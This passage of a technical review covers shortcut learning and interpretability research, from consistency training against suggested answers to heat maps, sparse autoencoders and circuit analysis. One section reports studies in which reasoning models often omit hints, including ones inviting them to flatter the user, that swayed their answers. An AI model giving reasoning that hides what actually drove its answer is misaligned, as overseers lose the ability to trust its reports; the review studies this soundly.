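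But the models also became less likely to follow correct suggestions. Gupta and colleagues used questions that the models answered wrongly on their own, and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of the questions. Afterwards, they followed both far less often. The drop for correct suggestions was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

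Ignoring every suggestion satisfies the objective, because the model then answers the same way with and without one. The training data also gave the model no reason to use the suggestions, which were right in only 239 of the 1,213 training questions (20%), less often than a random guess among four options (25%). A model can't be expected to distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones every time, since that would require already knowing the answers. It could still do better than ignoring them all, for instance by reconsidering an option it had underrated.

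The position of the suggestion also mattered: in training, it always came before the question. Every version removed 80–100% of the harmful changes when the suggestion came first in the test too, but the versions based on activations and attention removed only 14–28% when it came after the answer options. The models had learned to discount a suggestion in a particular place, which is a kind of shortcut.

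Measurements inside the models support this. Gupta and colleagues already knew that a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, carried suggestions to the answer. Where wrong suggestions still caused errors after consistency training, they reset these heads to the values they had without the suggestion. This corrected 60–91% of the errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had weakened the suggestion's influence but left this route in place.

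Gemma's apparent resistance to suggested answers after reinforcement learning came partly from a habit of answering "D", which it did on 54% of questions that contained no suggestion. A model with this habit seems to resist any suggestion of A, B or C. Under a stricter count that corrects for this, the training removed only 18% of the harmful changes when the suggestion came just after the options, and 10% when it came at the end of the prompt.

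A more selective version of the training data used the known right answers to teach the model to accept correct suggestions. The model kept more of the benefit from correct suggestions but resisted wrong ones less. Placing suggestions at several positions during training extended the resistance to suggestions at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the effect when the suggestion came first. These results all come from fairly small models that answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

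A different reward may work better. Gupta and colleagues point to work by Qian Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with suggestions that were right half the time and rewarded the model for correct answers whether or not the suggestion was right. Their models still did well when the suggestion was correct. With that reward, a model that ignores every suggestion misses some answers it could have got right.

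## Can an explanation reveal which cues a model used?

Most remedies for shortcuts work only if someone already knows the misleading cue. An engineer can test whether a model relies on an image's background by swapping the background and comparing the answers, but has no reason to try this without first suspecting the background. Finding the cue is a detection problem, so the engineer can miss a cue the model uses or raise a false alarm about one it doesn't use.

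Many engineers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training to account for a model's decision. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model actually used, whether or not it sounds plausible.

### How post-hoc explanations work

The most common kind is a heat map of the pixels that mattered. The simplest version computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over many noisy copies of the picture. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while it traces the gradient back through the network. Integrated gradients starts from a blank picture x̄, moves in a straight line to the real picture x, and averages the gradient along the way:

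contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂score/∂xᵢ da, with the gradient taken at x̄ + a(x − x̄)

For example, suppose a network judges from an X-ray of a hand whether a child has reached puberty, and its score for "not yet" is

score = b + max(0, 4t − 1)

Here b is the evidence from the bones, and t is the brightness of the spot where one hospital prints its tag, 1 with the tag and 0 without it. For a picture with b = 0.5 and a tag, the score is 3.5. The two methods give these values:

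| Picture and method | Bones | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| With tag, gradient | 1 | 4 |
| With tag, integrated gradients | 0.5 | 3 |
| Without tag, gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Without tag, integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0 |

Along the path from the blank picture to the tagged one, the gradient for the tag is 0 for the first quarter and 4 for the rest, so it averages 3. The contributions of the bones and the tag add up to the full score of 3.5. Both methods correctly show that the tag matters most when the picture has one, but on the untagged picture the same network seems to use only the bones.

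Concept scores test for a property that the inspector names. In the best-known method, TCAV, the inspector collects pictures that have the property, such as a tag, and fits a linear classifier that separates them from other pictures by the network's internal activations h. The weights of this classifier define a direction v, and the score is

∇ₕ(class score) · v

If it is positive, shifting the activations towards "tag" makes the class more likely.

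The third kind ranks training examples by their influence on a decision. The influence of training example i on test example t is

−∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i)

where the gradients are taken with respect to the parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This estimates how the loss on the test example would change if the training example counted for more. If the most influential examples for a tagged hand are all tagged, the inspector has a reason to be suspicious.

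### Known and unknown cues

These methods had some early successes. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But in other studies, people struggled to find a model's defects with such explanations. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues suggested that prior knowledge might explain the difference, since in most of the successful cases someone had already suspected the cue.

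To test this, they planted cues in three collections of pictures: hand X-rays to be sorted by stage of development, knee X-rays to be graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cue was a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always went with one class. To check that a network had learned the cue, they added it to pictures the network had not assigned to that class and counted how often the answer switched to that class. We will call a network reliant if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. The paper calls these networks spurious and normal.

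If a network relies on the tag, a perfect heat map of its decision on a tagged picture would mark only the tag. The researchers measured how closely the real maps resembled this ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random pictures score close to 0. They treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table also gives scores for clean networks, whose maps should not resemble the ideal at all.

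| Heat map of tagged pictures | Hands, reliant network | Hands, clean network | Dogs, reliant network | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An inspector who knows about the tag and looks at tagged pictures will therefore see it highlighted if the network relies on it. But the tag is also highlighted for clean networks, and almost as strongly on the dog pictures. With the plain gradient, the clean network's map was even closer to the ideal. This is possibly because a tag is a bright patch with sharp edges. Methods like guided backpropagation, which keep only positive values, are known to be insensitive to a network's later layers, so they may highlight such a patch regardless of how those layers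 use it.

False alarms matter more when few models are defective. Suppose one model in ten relies on a tag, and a method flags 90% of these models and 60% of the clean ones. Then only 14% of the flagged models rely on the tag.

For the blurred background, the maps failed even when the inspector knew what to look for. Their similarity to the ideal map was 0.13–0.21 on hands, 0.13–0.31 on knees and 0.29–0.35 on dogs. These scores may be low partly because the ideal marks the whole blurred area, although a network might need only some of it. A heat map also shows only where the evidence is. Blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels, so marking them does not show that their sharpness mattered. Similarly, Carter and colleagues found that remnants of 51 pixels were enough for a confident answer, but even a faithful map of them would mean nothing to most people.

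To imitate an inspector who doesn't know about the cue, the researchers compared maps of ordinary pictures from reliant and clean networks. When the planted cue was a tag, the similarity was 0.64–0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32–0.42 for the other three methods. They conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown tag. The similarity scores alone don't establish this for the other three methods, because their maps did differ. But a real inspector has only one network and so can't make this comparison, and a map of an untagged picture cannot mark a tag, as in the example with the hand.

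Concept scores raised fewer false alarms. They also distinguished reliant networks from clean ones when the inspector tested for the tag or the stripes, but not for the blur. When the inspector tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of reliant and clean networks were statistically indistinguishable. One method tries to find concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

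Influential training examples helped if the inspector started from a picture with the cue, because more of the top-ranked examples then contained it too. But a common check on this method, counting how many of the top-ranked examples share the test picture's class, can mislead. All the tagged training pictures belong to one class, so reliance on the tag can raise this count and make a defective network look better than a clean one.

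### People as inspectors

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about the possible spurious cues and left the other group to find them. The table gives the median answers.

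| Explanation shown | Clean, not told | Clean, told | Reliant, not told | Reliant, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the defective model in only one of the eight conditions, when they had concept scores and knew what to look for. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the defective model one point below the clean one, while people who saw no explanation rated them the same. But that lower rating was a 3, the middle of the scale, and an engineer who is undecided about a defective model may still release it. The influential examples made people more cautious about both models, so they did not help people distinguish the two.

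### Proposing cues and testing them

If the difficulty is that nobody thinks of the right cue, a program could suggest candidates and then test whether the model uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, do this for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text, for instance whether the second sentence contains a negation.
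2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. The method looks at examples where a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If the classifier doesn't give that label more often there than when the pattern is absent, the method drops the pattern.
4. One language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and another checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably, the pattern counts as a cue that the classifier uses.

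For MultiNLI's sentence pairs, the first step produced 625 proposed patterns, of which 172 were distinct and worked as programs. The researchers kept the ten best and tested whether two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, used them. BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Both models used word overlap as evidence that the second sentence follows from the first, and removing the overlap lowered the probability of that answer by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. The three patterns that only BERT used were all combinations of words associated with contradictions.

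The pattern most strongly associated with its label failed the test in both models. In this pattern, the first sentence contains a word like "always" and the second a word like "never". The researchers take the failure as evidence that models don't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. This evidence is weak because removing the pattern still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some of the patterns that passed. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm the effect.

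Nine out of ten is the share of suggested cues that BERT used. It is not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many cues the method failed to suggest. CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, gives a better indication of how many the method misses, because annotators have marked mentions of eight groups of people. Without access to these marks, the method found patterns that covered six of the eight groups, missing "male" and "female". A simpler search for single words associated with toxicity found none of them.

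Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns as group labels to retrain the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues had tested the same remedy with hand-assigned labels. BERT's worst-group accuracy on the comments rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in the earlier work.

The method can show that a classifier uses a cue, but not that the cue is spurious. In the toxicity task, the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot", which many people would consider a core cue. For film reviews, the method suggested words such as "excellent" and "terrible", and BERT showed no reliance on any of the 13 patterns that were common enough to test. But the edits had to preserve the meaning of the review, so they presumably replaced one word of praise with another. If so, the result shows that BERT doesn't depend on particular words of praise, but it could still use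 praise in general.

An inspector doesn't need to name the cue in advance, but a short program must be able to detect it, which rules out tone, topic and most of what matters in pictures. The edits are also imperfect. In a check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 kept the right answer. When several patterns occurred together, the method usually removed them together, so it may overstate the effect of each.

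### Removing features inside the network

Another approach starts from the network's internal features, which can reveal a cue that nobody has proposed. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Testing on similar data could not show whether the classifier had learned profession or gender. Group DRO and subsampling would not have helped either, because there were no male nurses or female professors to give more weight to.

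The classifier used the internal activations of Pythia, in a version with 70 million parameters. The researchers split these activations into features with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that represent each activation as a sum of a few components from a large collection. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answers:

effect of a feature = loss with the feature set to zero − normal loss

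Sixty-seven features had a substantial effect. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to a person's profession. Many of these promoted words associated with women. The researchers set all 55 features to zero and tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

| Classifier | Right about profession | Answer matches gender | Worst group right |
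|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time. The edited classifier came close to this, and after further training on the same one-sided data it did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers' judgement also worked better than measurement for choosing which features to remove. When they instead removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, as measured on the balanced data, worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%.

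The choice of unit was essential. Hardly any individual neurons had a recognisable meaning, so the researchers could not judge them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

The method requires no examples in which the two cues disagree, and in principle the inspector does not need to suspect a particular cue beforehand. The experiment did not test whether it works without that suspicion, because the researchers had built the dataset and knew that gender was the spurious cue. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants rejected the defective model only when they had concept scores and already knew which cues to look for. An inspector who had never thought of gender might still notice dozens of features for female-associated words, but a blinded study would be needed to test this. A less familiar cue could be harder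 to recognise. The autoencoders also failed to capture 1–15% of the variation in the activations, where a cue could remain hidden.

### Auditing the data

An inspector can also look for risky cues before anyone trains a model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, propose an audit called G-AUDIT, which gives two scores to every attribute A recorded with the data, such as a patient's age or the year of an image:

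utility = I(A; Y), detectability = I(A; Â)

I is the mutual information, rescaled to correct for chance agreement. Y is the label, and Â is a separate network's prediction of the attribute from the input. Utility is close to what we have called predictivity. An attribute is a risk if both scores are high.

If older patients have more malignant lesions, a network could guess a patient's age from the malignancy itself, so age would seem detectable even if the picture held no other trace of it. The researchers therefore train separate predictors on malignant and benign lesions. They don't separate the data by outcome when the inputs cause the outcome, as when a patient's condition leads to death in intensive care, because doing so can create a correlation between otherwise unrelated causes.

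They applied the audit to 25,331 pictures of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign, leaving out those with missing information.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the picture | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original height in pixels | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original width in pixels | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
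| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes have nothing to do with the patient. The researchers had resized all pictures to the same dimensions before the audit, so the original size must have left other traces, probably of the camera or the clinic. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but did not help predict malignancy in this collection, so training would not reward a network for using it as a shortcut. A network could still make more mistakes on some skin colours for other reasons, such as too few training examples.

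To test how much a cue with a utility of only 0.05 could affect a classifier, the researchers added to the pictures an artificial mark that was equally informative about the label and always detectable. They trained a classifier on these pictures, then tested it on pictures in which the mark always indicated the wrong class. The probability that the classifier ranked a random malignant lesion above a random benign one was about 0.2 lower than on pictures where the mark kept its usual relation to the label. This is close to a worst case, because real conditions rarely reverse a cue completely.

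The audit also works on other kinds of data. In medical notes that the researchers checked for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty was more useful than the patient's race or sex for two of the three tasks. In intensive-care records, one of the most detectable attributes was a missing temperature reading.

Unlike a heat map, an audit does not depend on whether people can see the cue. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, reliably identified almost imperceptible artefacts, according to its abstract. But an audit can only test attributes that someone has recorded, so it would miss a pen mark that appears in no table. The scores also don't show what a particular network will use. Hermann and colleagues found that networks favour cues that are easy to extract, but a network trained specifically to find an attribute may succeed even if the attribute is hard to extract.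 Someone with medical knowledge also has to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a flaw in the data or a legitimate sign of disease.

### A model's own account

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reading these steps might reveal which cues a model used. To test this, researchers add a hint to the prompt, look for cases where it influenced the answer, and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it.

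*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other language models, even after the researchers accounted for false positives. The researchers suspect that the cause is training with rewards based on fixed rules, but they can't confirm it because the developers have not published enough about all of the models.

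Models still often fail to acknowledge hints that influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) used another language model, Sonnet, to judge the reasoning in such cases. Averaged over five types of hint, the share of faithful accounts ranged from 39.8% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with DeepSeek-R1 at 66.6%. The type of hint mattered about as much as the model. Across models, the average was 73.8% for hints about the grader and 72.9% for hints involving unethical information, but only 34.2% for pressure to be consistent. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints about the grader 96.4% of the time but hints that invited it to flatter the user only 24.2% of the time, so testing it only with hints about the grader would make its reasoning seem far more trustworthy than it is.

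These rates are too low for anyone to rely on a single explanation, but an inspector who reads many has a better chance of finding the cue. If a model acknowledges a hint in 34.2% of the cases it influences, and the cases are independent, there is a 98% chance that the model will mention the hint in at least one of ten such cases. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a model that omits a hint once may omit it in every similar case. The inspector would also have to notice the one revealing explanation among many that contain nothing unusual.

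Planted hints are probably an easy case because they are explicit statements in the prompt, which a model can repeat in its reasoning. A habit learned in training, such as treating shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another, is not stated in the prompt, so the rates at which models acknowledge hints may not apply to it.

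## Can a decision that rests on very many cues be understood?

A model's written reasoning may leave out a cue that mattered, but a complete account could be just as useless if it listed more cues than anyone can understand. Whether a short and faithful explanation exists depends partly on how the evidence is spread over the cues.

In the earlier example of a vote among 1,000 independent cues, each cue agrees with the label 55% of the time. On a typical input, 550 cues support the right answer and 450 oppose it, a lead of 100. An explanation that names ten supporting cues accounts for a tenth of that lead. Without those ten, the vote would still be 540 to 450, so the decision did not depend on them. It would also be easy to name ten cues for the wrong answer, since 450 support it.

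Another common type of explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse a decision, for example by telling a loan applicant that $1,000 less debt would have been enough. Here such an explanation would be long, because 51 of the 550 supporting cues would have to switch sides to reverse the vote, and it would be one of many, because any 51 would do.

The problem is much smaller when a few cues dominate. Suppose that all 1,000 cues point the same way and that the k-th strongest contributes in proportion to 1/k². The top ten then supply 94% of the evidence. They supply 39% if the contributions fall only as 1/k, and 1% if all the contributions are equal.

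### One decision and the whole rule

The vote follows the majority of the 1,000 cues. Anyone who knows what the cues are can state this rule in a sentence and predict how it will behave if some cues fail, but an individual decision has no short explanation.

A large decision tree can be hard to understand as a whole even though each of its decisions is easy to explain. A balanced tree with 1,024 different outcomes contains 1,023 yes-or-no questions, too many to keep in mind. But each decision uses only ten of them, and those ten answers explain it exactly.

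The kind of understanding needed depends on the purpose. A patient may only want to know why a network classified one scan as malignant, but an engineer who wants to know how the network will perform at another hospital has to understand the rule it uses.

### Evidence that people cannot name

An explanation can also fail because the cues it lists mean nothing to people. Ilyas and colleagues conclude from their experiments that explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as models rely on non-robust features. Methods that make explanations look more sensible may hide predictive patterns. The researchers therefore think that human preferences about which patterns to use must be built into training.

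Their theory of two classes with normally distributed inputs shows how this could work. If the patterns in a picture vary independently, the best classifier gives each pattern a weight proportional to μ/σ², where ±μ is its average in the two classes and σ its standard deviation. Training against an adversary who can change the inputs slightly has the effect of replacing σ² with a larger value:

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

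A stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller λ. The table applies the formula to two invented patterns, with 1/λ = 0.1.

| Pattern | μ | σ | Accuracy alone | Weight, ordinary training | Weight, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 1 | 1 | 84.1% | 1 | 0.84 |
| Faint | 0.1 | 0.05 | 97.7% | 40 | 0.85 |

After ordinary training, a faithful heat map would mark almost only the faint pattern, which people might not be able to see. After adversarial training, the two patterns have nearly equal weights, so the map would also mark the one people can recognise. But accuracy on unaltered inputs falls from 98.7% to 86.4%, because the model relies less on the faint pattern, which was the better evidence.

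The argument is sound for a model that depends on patterns people cannot understand, but it is less certain how many models do. Springer and colleagues found that some non-robust features are fragments of visible patterns, which people might learn to describe. A model can also sometimes be robust without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case in which several classifiers are perfectly accurate, and adversarial training finds one that is also robust.

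### Simple models on structured data

If a complicated model is so hard to explain, it may be better not to use one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretability always requires giving up accuracy. The claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables whose columns have a clear meaning.

Rudin's best-known example predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

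1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

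An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising

share of training examples misclassified + λ · (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm keeps an additional rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but took less than a minute on these data.

COMPAS is a weak benchmark, however. Rudin notes that experts designed it without machine learning, and that it would probably be interpretable if the company published it. Comparisons with machine-learning methods are more relevant. Standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted repeat offences about equally well, and did equally well in a 2018 credit-data competition organised by the company FICO. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Understanding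 the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

Rudin argues that this might happen often because a finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and if that set of models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. This is plausible but not guaranteed. Rudin also cites a figure that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. In the vote of 1,000 weak cues, the best rule that uses nine of them, the top of that range, is right only 62% of the time. No short list of those cues comes close to the full vote, although a simple model could still do well if someone found a better way to describe the data.

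Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations in principle, arguing that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, so nobody would need the original. This is right for explanations of a whole rule, but a single decision by a large tree can be explained exactly by its path through the tree, which is far shorter than the tree. Rudin is right, though, that an explanation can imitate a model's answers without being faithful to how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. But COMPAS might have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

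Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. The network uses this comparison to classify the bird, so this part of the explanation is faithful. However, the network also learns how to measure similarity, and it might rate two heads as similar because of patterns that people cannot see.

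### Superposition

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. This is hard to do one neuron at a time, because many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this happens because a layer can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which they call superposition.

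The simplest case is two features that share one dimension. The value +1 indicates the first feature, −1 the second, and 0 neither. A later layer can recover the first feature by replacing negative values with zero, and the second by reversing the sign and then doing the same. This fails when both features are active at once, because they cancel out. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), this kind of readout recovers almost all of the features' variation as they become rarer, while a purely linear readout always misses at least half.

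Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of different importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

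Each direction in a pentagon is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. If one feature is active, a readout along a neighbouring direction picks up cos 72° = 0.31 of it, and a readout along either of the other two picks up cos 144° = −0.81. In a simplified version, each feature is either 0 or 1, and the readout subtracts 0.31, then replaces negative results with zero. The table shows what it recovers.

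| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the readout identifies it clearly, though the signal is weakened. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the readout misses both and indicates feature 2, which is inactive. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 8% of inputs. If each is active half the time, this rises to 81%. Overlap therefore does much less harm when features are rarely active.

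Many more features can share a layer with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A large network could store many rarely needed skills this way. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. A neuron that responds to several properties does not prove superposition. As Shi and colleagues point out, neurons also respond to several properties when features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons.

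### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores overlapping features, researchers can try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, the method Marks and colleagues used to find the features related to gender. It takes the layer's activations x, computes the strengths fᵢ of a large number of possible features, and reconstructs the activations by adding up their directions dᵢ:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

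x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts w, b and d to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few features. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise make the penalty negligible by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

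In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained autoencoders of three sizes.

| Features in the autoencoder | Inactive in a sample of 10 million tokens | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
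| 33.6 million | 65% | about 11.7 million |

Many of the features were easy to recognise. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to more abstract things, such as sarcasm or errors in code. Changing the strength of a feature could also change what the model wrote, often in the way the researchers expected.

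On average, fewer than 300 of the 34 million features were active on any one token. That is still far too many for a short explanation, and they come from only one layer. Some of them may not affect the next word, so a useful explanation would also have to measure the effect of each.

The reconstructions may have missed up to 35% of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues also say that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to test whether it faithfully captures the model's computations.

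Later work has raised further doubts. Shi and colleagues and another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), list instability among the known problems with autoencoders. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can find different features, which makes it unclear which set, if either, describes the units the network itself uses. Shi and colleagues also cite work by Korznikov and colleagues on autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests, so a good score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

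The number of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the autoencoder grows. An explanation of the same decision could therefore contain one feature or three.

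### Strong and weak representations

Measuring an explanation by the variance it captures assumes that important features cause large variations in the activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that this assumption can fail. They trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 bits to report two properties of each list through separate outputs. The easy property was the value of one particular bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd or even.

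The network learned to report both properties perfectly, even on new lists. But in the last layer before the outputs, the easy property accounted for far more of the variance. In a plot of the activations along the two directions in which they varied most, the points formed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy property. Someone looking at the plot would conclude that the network had learned only that property.

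The gap arose partly because the network learned the easy property first. When the researchers trained the network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. It also arose partly because a network can compute a hard property in several ways, using different intermediate results. When the researchers also counted the variance due to any combination of the four relevant bits, the gap disappeared, but only in networks that had learned the hard property first.

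Lampinen and colleagues found that some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed this bias. *Representation biases* (2025) notes that other researchers have seen similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

The variance that an autoencoder leaves unexplained could therefore contain complex features that strongly affect the output. No experiment has shown this in Claude 3 Sonnet, but the 65% figure does not rule it out.

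### Arithmetic from many small rules

The explanation may remain long even when researchers can describe most of the parts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out steps. They analysed four models, mainly Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta.

To find the parts that mattered, the researchers replaced one component's activations with those from a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and the middle and later layers then raised the scores of likely answers. When they kept only these components and replaced all others with their average activations, the correct answer kept 96% of its score, where 0% is the score with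 every component replaced.

In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the right answers. Many of these neurons followed a narrow rule. One, for example, was active on subtraction problems whose answer was between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of numbers in that range. A single rule like this can't determine the answer, but several can narrow it down. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers that end in 8, both neurons would raise 158, 168 and 178. If a third raised the scores of numbers below 160, only 158 would be raised by all three.

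For each of the four basic operations, an automatic procedure compared the 3,200 most important neurons with a list of such rules and matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule. An overlap of just over 60% between the problems that activated a neuron and those that fitted a rule was enough to count as a match, so some of the descriptions may be quite rough.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method like the one children learn at school or a memorised list of every answer. This resembles the vote of many weak cues, except that the rules are specialised and their errors need not be independent. We can understand a typical rule and how the rules combine, but a complete explanation of the answer "158" would still have to list many small contributions. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so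 learning how the model subtracts explains only part of how it adds.

### Networks trained to be sparse

Researchers can train networks to have fewer connections so that they are easier to interpret after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

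They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the loss below a fixed limit. The remaining circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. To check that a circuit was responsible for the behaviour, they removed only that circuit, and performance dropped sharply.

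The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching closing mark.

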